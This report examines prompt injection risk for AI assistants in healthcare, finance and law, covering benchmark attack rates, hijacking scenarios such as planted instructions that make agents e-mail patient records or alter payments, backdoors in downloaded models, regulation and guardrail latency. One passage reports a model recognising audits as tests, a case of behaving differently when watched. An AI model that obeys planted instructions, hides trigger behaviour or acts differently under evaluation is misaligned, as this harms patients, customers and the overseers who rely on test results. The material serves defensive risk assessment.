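Those scenarios were artificial. *FrontierBreach*, published in November 2026 by PromptArmor, the start-up that found the vLex flaw, instead takes its tasks from GDPval, a public collection of professional assignments. One task asks the agent to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. PromptArmor added injections modelled on attacks it had seen elsewhere. An attack succeeds if it achieves the attacker's objective, such as stealing data, installing ransomware or changing a system without permission. PromptArmor says its checks are deterministic, meaning that fixed rules decide the outcome rather than a judge model.

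Each model attempted every case five times at a medium reasoning setting. Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across the original 21 models. Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor added later, did best.

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
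| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.1% | ±6.8 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

PromptArmor sells AI risk reports and chose the attacks itself, so its exact rates deserve some caution. Its ranking of the models is more useful because it gave them all the same kind of test.

The margins of error are probably too narrow. The percentages fit 210 runs per model, which would mean 42 cases with five runs each. Five runs of one case are not five independent tests, since an injection that works on a model once is likely to work again. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% would be five successful attacks, and all five could have come from one case. The small number of cases also limits comparisons between industries. If the 42 cases cover several sectors, only a handful resemble the work of a given hospital or bank, and only a very large difference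 between sectors would be meaningful.

A hospital may also be unable to buy the best-performing model. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google was giving access only to vetted cyber defenders in late October.

The way a benchmark counts repeated runs can change the reported failure rate. The security company Alice, whose scenarios include finance and healthcare, runs each scenario three times and counts a failure if any run goes wrong. If a model failed 10% of runs at random, its reported failure rate would be 27% (1 − 0.9³). A buyer who compared one supplier's per-run rate of 10% with another's three-run rate of 27% might see a difference that did not exist.

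### How developers' own figures compare

Developers usually publish lower attack success rates than FrontierBreach. In OpenAI's own tests, 0.21% of attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded, compared with 7.6% in PromptArmor's tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's scores for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, which would mean that about one indirect attack in 35 succeeds. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an assistant that reads letters or invoices.

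Anthropic has also published less favorable results. *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate* (AgentShield) describes a test of the company's browser agent with Claude Opus 4.8, in which an adaptive attacker worked on 129 web environments that the developers had kept out of training. The hijack rate was 31.5% before any safeguards took effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Opus 5 had a rate of 10.0% in FrontierBreach.

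The results for Google's models show how much depends on the test:

| Target | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Gemini models | Attacks reused from a public contest | Under 1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | FrontierBreach | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Group of AI attackers, 150 attempts per scenario | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | The same attackers, up to 320 attempts | 34% |

The last two rows give the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, so they should be higher than the success rate per attempt. They are still the better guide for a bank whose attackers can try repeatedly.

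### Hosting a model to keep data private

Many hospitals and law firms prefer to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. Goh and colleagues note that privacy rules often push health systems to do this. Patient records then never reach an outside AI company.

But the open-weight models in these tests resist injection poorly. Half the FrontierBreach attacks on Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded, five times the rate for Claude Fable 5.2. In the test by Kurakin and colleagues, the attackers broke 99 of 100 scenarios on each of three open-weight models, including Kimi K3. Local hosting protects records from the supplier, but a planted instruction can still make the agent e-mail those records to a stranger.

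Self-hosting also lets attackers refine an injection unseen, because they can download the same model and test it on their own machines. The hospital has to build its own protective layers, which a commercial supplier would otherwise provide.

A downloaded model could have been tampered with in ways that exam scores don't reveal and further training may not remove. Goh and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which planted behaviour survived later safety training. They advise buyers to get a verifiable record of where a model came from and who has modified it, then test the model for hidden triggers.

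One advantage of local hosting for assurance is that the hospital decides when the model changes, so its test results stay valid until it chooses to upgrade. If a private system reads outside documents, it is sensible to assume that injections will often succeed and to give the agent no way to send data out.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a bank runs 100 attacks on its assistant and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the tests are independent, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

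(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 100 clean tests, the bank can rule out a rate much above 3%. The last column below shows what could happen if the true rate equaled the upper bound and an attacker made 100 independent attempts.

| Tests without a success | Upper bound on the rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

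The middle row follows from 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63. Even the 0.1% rate in the bottom row leaves a large bank exposed. If an attacker sent a planted transfer to 10,000 customers and all of them asked the assistant about it, the attacker would expect about ten successes.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that the test attacks resemble real ones. Attackers deliberately violate the last assumption by searching for an attack that works instead of picking one at random. In the Google DeepMind study, the weaker attackers broke none of 100 scenarios, which suggests an upper bound of 3% on their success rate. That bound did not apply to a stronger attacker, which broke 13% of the same scenarios with the same number of attempts.

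The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it can overestimate or underestimate attackers' success. Some cases resist every attempt while others fail quickly, so repeated attempts on a fixed set of cases may achieve less than the formula predicts. The attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 8% at the first attempt to 50% with unlimited attempts, whereas independent attempts would eventually have reached 100%. Attackers also learn, which can raise their success above the prediction. Against Gemini 4 Argon, their success rate rose from 13% after 150 attempts to 34% after 320, whereas an equal chance at each attempt would have given about 26%. With only 100 scenarios, luck could explain that difference, and the same calculation came close to the real result on two older Gemini models.

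An attack that succeeds against one model can also work on others. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a month-long contest in which about 60,000 of more than 2 million attempted attacks succeeded, or about 3%. Every agent failed at least once, and 15% to 50% of successful attacks also worked on another model. An attacker who has broken one bank's assistant therefore has a much better chance of breaking another bank's.

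### Retesting, monitoring and rehearsal

An upgrade can make a system less secure. In FrontierBreach, where lower percentages are better, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 50.0%, compared with 31.4% for the older Kimi K3. Grok improved from 91.4% in version 4.5 to 33.3% in version 4.7. An operator should treat a new model or a reworded system prompt as untested, since even small changes in wording can alter which instructions a model follows.

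Running a fixed list of attacks quickly shows whether an update has reopened an old vulnerability, though it can't show that a system is secure. Small changes in the attack success rate are harder to detect. A team would need to run about 2,300 independent attacks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. A smaller firm will do better to focus on the few attacks that would harm it most and to add every successful attack to its list.

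New attacks keep appearing between releases. Google says that for its office software, staff and outside researchers continuously look for new types of injection, specialist teams test them and engineers update the defences. A hospital can't run a process like this, but it can ask its supplier how often it tests for new attacks and updates its defences, and when it last did so.

Laboratory results may not hold in use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge model found internal signs that Mythos took the situation for a test and linked them to a real choice it made. These were general audits of behaviour, not injection tests, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting how the awareness changed the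 results. One partial remedy is to test the live system through its ordinary channels, for example by sending a letter with a harmless planted instruction about a fictitious patient.

To monitor the system, the operator needs to keep the exact text the model received, its answer and every tool call, and protect these records as carefully as the patient's or client's file. Software can then flag events that should be rare, such as a payment to a new account or an assistant opening records unrelated to the case. Staff should also read a random sample of complete cases, because the software will not flag a missing clause or allergy.

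A rehearsal tests staff as well as software. A hospital might place a false guideline in a copy of its library and time how long staff take to notice it, switch off the assistant, return to manual work and find every patient whose answer drew on the document. Staff also have to clear the assistant's saved summaries, or the false advice may return in a later conversation, as it did at Doctronic. The exercise could begin with a warning e-mail from a stranger to the usual support address, to check whether a report like Mindgard's would reach someone who can act on it.

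## What regulators and professional bodies expect

Most of the rules that apply to language models in hospitals, banks and law firms are older than the models and require security only in general terms. No regulator tells a hospital, for example, to test for prompt injection by planting a false guideline in its own library and timing the response. The rules also differ in legal force. Breaking a law or regulation can lead to a fine or a lawsuit. Supervisors' guidance isn't binding, but bank inspectors work from it. A bar association's ethics opinion isn't binding either, but it interprets conduct rules that lawyers must follow.

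### Agents for low-risk tasks only

The broadest advice comes from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advised organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. This voluntary advice is for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry.

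The agencies mention prompt injection by name. In one of their examples, a phishing e-mail causes an agent that monitors an inbox to download malware. They also warn that web search can bring indirect injections into an agent's input.

One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the hospital's invoice assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. In the logs, these actions look like a trusted agent's normal work, which delays detection. The agencies therefore object to software that checks permissions only at start-up. An operator can still set the limits in advance, but the software should apply them to every request.

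Taken literally, the advice rules out much of what the three sectors want from agents, because sending a payment is not low-risk, and patient records and legal advice to clients are sensitive. A bank could argue that an agent that can only draft payments to registered accounts is doing low-risk work, since the risk depends on what the agent can do. The same argument doesn't work for sensitive data, because narrowing an agent's permissions doesn't make a medical record less sensitive. A hospital that lets an agent read records is therefore departing from the advice.

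The agencies' reasons for their stricter advice, such as immature standards and gaps in security tools, may weaken with time. Financial supervisors have already taken another approach. The American examiners' framework of November 2026 assumes that banks will use AI for credit decisions and payments, and calls for stronger controls where the potential harm is greater. Two US agencies helped write the stricter advice, so an American bank can find official support for either position. A bank that lets an agent handle payments would be wise to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

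### Voluntary standards from NIST

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. Its companion document for generative AI, published in July 2024, describes direct and indirect prompt injection and recommends red teaming. In January 2026, NIST asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents and named indirect prompt injection as one of the threats.

NIST is also adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including agents. Federal agencies must use that catalogue, and many private organisations choose to. The adapted controls may matter more to a hospital than another general framework, because the hospital's security staff already know how to implement and audit such controls. None of this work sets a maximum attack success rate for a system.

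### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will legally require providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to make them suitably accurate, robust and secure. A system must withstand outsiders who try to change its behaviour or output by exploiting its weaknesses. The article lists several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err and tampering with training data. Prompt injection isn't on the list, but a referral letter containing injected instructions fits the general wording.

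In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these duties. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Many of the systems in the three sectors are not high-risk under the Act:

| System | High-risk? |
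|---|---|
| Software that judges whether a person should get a loan | Yes |
| Bank assistant that answers questions about an account | Not listed |
| Triage of emergency patients | Yes |
| Medical device with AI that needs an outside safety assessment | Yes |
| Tool that helps a judge research or apply the law | Yes |
| Law firm's contract review or disclosure tool | Not listed |

The Act classifies systems by purpose, regardless of who can write their input. Article 15 therefore doesn't apply to an assistant like Bunq's, although anyone can send it text with a two-cent transfer. The article covers a court's research tool, but not the tool that the parties' lawyers use on the same documents.

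Hospitals and banks that use a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act also requires providers to design systems so that these people can stay aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much. However, experiments on human approval suggest that awareness alone achieves little.

### The gap in American model-risk guidance

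American banks have long followed official guidance on model risk, the danger of relying on a model that is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other federal regulators replaced their 2011 version. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the new guidance, which covers development, testing, monitoring and products bought from suppliers. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

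Banking regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their new model risk management guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". They also said that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance. The consultancy Patomak notes in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* that a bank's own governance should still cover these tools.

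Because of the exclusion, the guidance may apply to a filter that screens for prompt injection but not to the assistant that the filter protects. The regulators define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A screening model that gives each payment description a score between 0 and 1 seems to fit this definition. The assistant is excluded because it is generative. Fixed rules on who may receive a payment, which limit the damage when the filter fails, are outside the definition too.

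The regulators said in April that they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence*, published on 4 November 2026, partly fills this gap. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "Super Intelligence" for what American law calls artificial intelligence, not for machines that outperform people. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, and a person reviewed and approved the text.

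The OCC's supervisory framework is for the examiners who inspect banks. It creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). It will probably have more influence than this suggests, because banks usually comply closely with such guidance, as Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*.

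The OCC suggests assigning each software use to a risk tier based on the harm it could cause, how much authority the bank gives the software and how closely people oversee it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication, so a simple rule-based program that can start transactions may pose a greater risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether a decision is reversible, how sensitive the data is and how many permissions the system has. The framework includes a sample method for assigning tiers, but banks do not have to use it.

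This approach suits prompt injection well because it starts from what a hijacked system could do. But none of these factors directly covers whether a stranger can write text that the system reads, so a bank should add that factor itself. Otherwise, two assistants with the same permissions would fall into the same tier even if one reads only the bank's own manuals and the other reads payment descriptions, which strangers can write.

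The OCC distinguishes between having a person approve an action before it happens and having a person monitor the system with the power to intervene. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the person monitoring must have both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. An employee who receives an alert after an instant payment has gone out has the authority to intervene but can no longer do so. The OCC's framework also links the amount of human involvement to the number of decisions, which makes sense because people quickly tire of approving requests.

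Examiners may treat an agent's permissions and access to tools as part of its attack surface. A bank that removes an e-mail tool its agent doesn't need can therefore present this as a security measure. Other cybersecurity controls cover identity and access, the integrity of data and models, and recovery from incidents.

The extent, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how important the model's use is. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious damage, such as a successful prompt injection.

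Before launch and after a major change, a bank may record an agent's purpose, what it must not do, who or what can start it, which data it can reach and when to suspend it. In PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026), the lawyer Alexander D. Boyd recommends starting with this kind of record, including who can shut the tool down. Boyd considers it especially important for agents that can change account records or carry out transactions.

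The framework's guiding principle and its six main pillars do not mention prompt injection. They cover it indirectly, by referring to the possible "failure or misuse" of an agent and to controls against unauthorised actions. Examiners can easily raise injection under several headings, but they have to know about it already.

### Other pressure on American banks

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agencies' umbrella organisation published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI. Smaller banks may therefore face detailed questions even though the federal model-risk guidance is mainly for large banks.

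The Treasury Department has also supplied voluntary material. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) describes a glossary and a risk management framework from February, the first two of six planned resources. The framework contains 230 control objectives. In its *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the law firm Lowenstein predicts that examiners will use these objectives as a checklist and ask where each control operates and who is responsible for it. There is some reason to doubt this prediction, because Lowenstein sells advice on such matters and the OCC insists that it has set no new expectations. Still, naming one person responsible for each defence takes little effort, and it could have helped at Doctronic, where the support system closed Mindgard's warning twice.

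The federal council that writes examination handbooks for banks has not issued one on AI, according to *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations* by the accounting firm BNN. BNN expects examiners to rely on existing standards for security, suppliers and operations.

Some existing standards are binding. Security rules under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 require banks to protect customer information against foreseeable threats, test their main controls and oversee their suppliers. The rules do not mention prompt injection, but several governments have publicly warned about it, so a bank would now struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

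Supervisors seem more worried about criminals who use AI than about attacks on a bank's own assistant. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that the OCC warned in May that AI helps criminals commit fraud and makes cyberattacks faster and larger. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three leading American regulators have been questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they use Chinese technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The question about control covers agents hijacked by any means.

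Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks formally. The senator argued that these policies could obstruct the oversight that growing AI risks require. The objection has some force for prompt injection, because formal criticism is hardest to justify before a weakness has caused any loss, even though that is the best time for an examiner to find it and have it fixed.

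### Agents that act for a bank's customers

A bank can restrict its own assistant, but customers may also use their own agents to log in and pay bills. The bank doesn't choose the model behind such an agent, can't see its instructions and doesn't know what it has read. A payment the agent makes may result from instructions planted in a web page it visited earlier. Under operational resilience, the OCC's framework covers outside agents that use a bank's channels. Morrison Foerster says a bank may plan how to detect, contain and suspend them.

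Banks commonly forbid customers to share their login details, which on its face includes giving them to an agent. The ban is hard to enforce because an agent using an ordinary browser can look much like the customer. Limits on actions are more dependable because they work whether the customer or the agent is using the account. The bank can cap transfers or require the customer to confirm each new payee on a separate device.

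European law supports this approach. Under the EU's payment services rules, a customer's approval of an online payment normally applies to one amount and one payee, and it becomes invalid if software changes either afterwards. This stops an attacker from swapping the account number after approval, much like the final check in SecureClaw. It doesn't help if the customer approves the wrong account or lets the agent do the approving. Banks can also skip the full check for some small payments and for payees the customer has marked as trusted.

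The same rules require companies that start payments for customers to hold a licence and identify themselves to the bank. These requirements suit a payment company better than a general-purpose agent that logs in as the customer.

In the United States, it is less clear who bears the loss. Regulation E obliges banks to refund most unauthorised electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, and the official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal obtained the login details by fraud. An American customer who typed a password into a fake request like the one in the Bunq demonstration would therefore have a good claim. But if a customer willingly gives someone access, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that they no longer are. The rule was written for people, such as a relative with a bank card. A bank could argue that it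 also covers an agent, and the customer could reply that the attacker in effect took over the agent's access by fraud. Until courts or regulators decide, customers who use such agents cannot count on a refund.

### DORA and the British rules on resilience

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, has applied since 17 January 2025. It binds banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies, whether or not they use AI. It does not mention prompt injection, but several duties bear on it:

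- Firms must test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year.
- Regulators can require the most significant firms to undergo a simulated attack, based on real threats, at least every three years.
- Contracts with technology suppliers must cover security, incidents and how the firm can leave. For critical functions, they must also give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier.
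- Firms must report major incidents quickly.

A bank that rents a language model to process payments would have to apply these duties to the model. The yearly test does not have to cover prompt injection, so a bank could meet the requirement with an ordinary network test. A simulated attack based on real threats is more likely to cover injection, now that criminals are planting instructions in web pages and invoices.

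British regulators require banks, insurers and payment firms to identify their important business services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the most disruption the service can suffer without causing intolerable harm. The tolerance must include a length of time, and firms have had to be able to stay within it since 31 March 2025. These rules are binding. They do not mention prompt injection, but they matter when a bank has to switch off a hijacked agent. If the agent prepares payments and the bank's tolerance is one day, staff must be able to take over within that day.

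Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised this approach as too passive and asked the authority for practical guidance by the end of the year. Meanwhile, Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Better plans would limit the damage from an attack that stops a service, but they would help less against an injection that only changes the service's answers to customers.

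### Medical devices and software that advises doctors

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with some exceptions that Congress made in 2016. Since 2023, it has also set binding security requirements for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer, not the hospital, must have a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses, show reasonable assurance that the device is secure and list its software components.

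The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the cybersecurity requirements for medical devices in guidance that it rewrote in June 2025 and adjusted in early 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer who ignores it will probably have trouble getting approval. It recommends threat modelling and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, but does not discuss prompt injection. A separate FDA draft from January 2025, on devices that use AI, lists threats such as poisoned training data, stolen models and inputs made to mislead a model. The list does not name prompt injection, but hidden text in a scan would count as an input made to mislead a model.

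One exception to the US definition of a medical device covers software that supports a health professional's decisions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to check the reasons for its recommendations independently instead of relying mainly on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on this exception in January 2026. Software for urgent decisions is likely to remain a device, because the professional has no time to check the reasons.

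The likely results for common uses are as follows:

| Use | Likely position under American device law |
|---|---|
| General chatbot that a patient asks about symptoms | Outside review if its maker does not market it for medical use |
| Assistant that books appointments or drafts notes | Usually outside review |
| Assistant that gives a doctor treatment options and checkable reasons | Outside review if it meets every condition of the exception |
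| Tool that tells a clerk how urgent a referral is | Possibly a device, because a clerk is not a health professional |
| Chatbot marketed to patients for diagnosis or treatment | Usually a device |
| Software that looks for tumours in scans | A device |

The models that recommended thalidomide and opioids in the experiments by Lee and colleagues were general-purpose products, so they fall in the first row. They can influence a patient's treatment without the FDA having reviewed their security. Reviewing every chatbot that can discuss health would be impractical, but the FDA decides what to review by the maker's intended use, which doesn't affect how much harm an attacker can do.

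Prompt injection also weakens the reasoning behind the exception for doctors. Congress assumed that a professional who can see the reasons for a recommendation can catch a bad one. A forged guideline supplies a convincing reason for a bad recommendation, so software that relies on this exception should also show who could have written or changed each source.

A state can't remove these federal requirements. Utah could relax its own rules for the Doctronic pilot, but not the law on medical devices.

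### Patients' records

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the American law on health information, binds most hospitals, doctors and health insurers, along with suppliers that handle patient records for them. All of them must protect electronic records against "reasonably anticipated" threats, assess their risks, control access and review system activity. The suppliers must also sign contracts committing them to protect the data. The rule does not mention AI or prompt injection.

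The Security Rule's general wording clearly covers some attacks. If a planted instruction makes an assistant e-mail records to a stranger, the hospital has failed to prevent a disclosure. The rule also protects records from improper alteration, so it would cover an attack that saves a false dose in a patient's file. An attack that only makes the assistant show a doctor a false summary is harder to classify, because no record has changed and no data has leaked. The patient may still come to harm, but the rule offers little protection against this.

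In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter rule that would require hospitals to keep an inventory of their technology, scan for weaknesses at least every six months, run a penetration test every year and be able to restore critical systems within 72 hours. In its explanation of the proposal, the department said that risk assessments should include AI tools that handle patient data, but the proposed requirements do not mention prompt injection. Hospitals still have to meet the existing rule for now, and organisations would have about 240 days to comply with the new one after its final version appeared.

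HIPAA generally does not protect test results that a patient pastes into a consumer chatbot, because the company that runs the chatbot is not acting for a hospital or insurer. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about privacy, and the makers of some health apps must report data breaches to it.

Hospitals also have voluntary guidance, issued in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It recommends that hospitals oversee their AI tools, protect patient data, monitor quality and report safety incidents. A confidential reporting system could be particularly useful against prompt injection, since a hospital that finds a planted guideline could warn others that use the same library.

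### Lawyers' professional duties

In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The association cannot discipline lawyers, but most states base their binding conduct rules on its model rules, so state authorities take its opinions seriously. The opinion does not discuss prompt injection, but three of the duties it covers apply to that risk.

Lawyers must be competent, which includes reasonably understanding the tools they use and their limits, though they do not have to become experts. A litigator should probably now know that a PDF can contain text that is invisible on the page, since courts have punished people for planting it.

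Lawyers must also keep client information confidential. Under the opinion, they should consider who could see what they type into a tool, and obtain informed consent before putting client information into one that learns from its inputs. A standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. This advice is mainly about leaks through the supplier or other users. But an injection in an opponent's document could also make the firm's own tool reveal the information. A contract that forbids the supplier to train on client data wouldn't prevent this. The firm would have to stop the tool from accessing the firm's advice to the client while it reads the opponent's documents.

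Finally, partners must supervise the lawyers, staff and outside services that work for them, so they need clear policies and training. The amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. Under the opinion, for example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarize many long contracts need not read every contract in full if they first tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

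This advice is reasonable for ordinary errors but risky if an opponent wrote the contracts. The small set may contain no planted text, in which case the test measures only how the tool handles documents without it. The opponent needs to hide only one sentence in one contract that nobody reads. A firm should reserve this shortcut for documents in which the other side could not have planted text, or at least compare the visible text of each contract with the text the model receives.

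Court guidance has begun to address prompt injection. The judiciary of England and Wales included a warning about hidden "white text" in the October 2025 update to its AI guidance for judges. The guidance is advisory and does not bind the lawyers who appear in court. Brazil's National Council of Justice went further in June 2026 with a technical note that deals directly with hidden instructions.

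Courts have punished offenders without new laws. The Brazilian fines were based on the general duty to litigate in good faith, and American lawyers who hid instructions would be subject to existing rules against dishonesty. These rules cover the attacker but give little guidance to a firm that fails to notice an attack.

Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 502, accidentally disclosing privileged documents in a federal case does not waive the privilege if its holder took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and acted promptly to correct it. The official notes say that using advanced software to find privileged documents may count as a reasonable step. It is unclear whether this applies to software that nobody tested against injection. A firm can avoid the argument by asking the judge in advance for an order that disclosure will not waive the privilege. The order would protect the firm's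 legal position, but the opponent would still have read the advice.

### No limit on attacks or waiting

None of these binding rules sets a maximum attack success rate, false positive rate or response time for an AI system. Attack results depend so heavily on the test that a legal limit of 1% would mean little unless the law also specified the test, and suppliers would then train their models to pass it. Regulators could more usefully require suppliers to publish their test conditions along with the results.

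The time limits that do exist mostly concern what happens after something has gone wrong:

| Rule | Time limit |
|---|---|
| DORA, first report of a major incident | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and at most 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it |
| American bank regulators, notice of a serious computer incident | 36 hours after the bank determines that one has occurred |
| HIPAA, notice to patients of a data breach | Without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after discovery |
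| Proposed HIPAA revision, restoring critical systems | 72 hours after the loss |
| British resilience rules | The firm sets its own limit for each important service |

Most of these reporting deadlines run from when the organisation recognises the incident. If an injection causes a model to omit a contract clause or distort a medical summary, the organisation may never notice, and the deadline may never start. An organisation with poor monitoring will therefore report fewer incidents than one that looks for them.

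| Field | Required | Advised | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | In the EU, resistance to attack for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks; red teaming | A test for injection that buyers could use to compare products |
| Finance | Protection of customer data, oversight of suppliers and incident reports; yearly tests of critical systems under DORA | In the OCC's framework, controls that grow with the possible harm | Clear rules on losses caused by a customer's own agent |
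| Healthcare | Security of internet-connected devices; risk assessment and access control for patient records | Threat modelling, penetration testing and monitoring | Security review of general chatbots that patients use for medical advice |
| Law | Competence, confidentiality and supervision under state conduct rules | Informed consent for tools that learn from client data; in England and Brazil, alertness to hidden text | A standard for checking an opponent's documents before a model reads them |

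## How checks add up to waiting time, and how much waiting people accept

No regulator limits an assistant's response time, so each organisation has to work out how long its checks take and whether its users can wait.

When checks run one after another, their times add up. Suppose a bank screens each question with a small classifier (75 milliseconds), a filter for personal data (120 milliseconds) and an outside service that checks the topic (250 milliseconds). In sequence, they delay the model by 445 milliseconds. If all three start together, the delay falls to 250 milliseconds, the time taken by the slowest check.

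Requests are as likely to meet a slow check when the checks run in parallel as when they run one after another. If each of the three checks is randomly slow for 1% of requests, about 3% of requests meet at least one slow check either way. Parallel checks also have to be independent. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns of errors when a check rewrites the input while others are reading it. A filter that removes patients' names therefore has to finish before any check that should see the cleaned text starts.

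An agent that is checked at every step adds the delay each time. Over 20 steps, a 75-millisecond classifier adds 1.5 seconds, and a judge model that takes 1.5 seconds adds half a minute. More checks also make it more likely that at least one will be unusually slow. If each of 20 checks independently has a 1% chance of being slow, 18% of tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰) will include a slow check, so an operator who looks only at each check's 99th percentile may underestimate how many tasks are delayed. The share is lower if slow checks cluster, for instance when an overloaded provider slows several steps of the same task.

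Retries produce some of the longest waits. In *The Refusal Latency Tax*, Pan describes systems that reword a request and try again when the model refuses to answer. The user then waits for two model calls and two rounds of checks, often because of a false alarm.

### Checking an answer that appears as the model writes it

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing text while the model is still writing. If software checks the complete answer first, the user sees nothing until the model has finished. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that, over 20 requests to GPT-4o, the first words appeared after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. But the streaming setup showed users text before checking it, so part of the time saved came from giving up protection.

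A compromise is to hold back one piece of the answer at a time. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*, the company's software uses 200-token pieces by default. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes four seconds to fill one, a wait the user would still notice. Smaller pieces appear sooner but require more checks, and each check covers less of the context.

Amazon's cloud service offers both arrangements. By default, it scans each piece of text before the user sees it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that showing text before the scan finishes adds no delay, but users may see inappropriate text and the service cannot mask sensitive information. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends unchecked streaming only for low-risk uses. A hospital should follow that advice, because a patient may have already read a wrong dose by the time it is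 removed from the screen.

A faster design checks one sentence while the model writes the next, so the user's screen stays slightly behind the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, simulated this with answers of 160 tokens in 16 pieces and a check that takes 36 milliseconds:

| Arrangement | Added time at 20 to 160 tokens a second | Added time at 320 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
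| One check after the complete answer | 36 ms | 36 ms |
| Model stops for a check after each piece | 576 ms | 576 ms |
| Check runs while the model writes the next piece | 36 ms | 102.5 ms |

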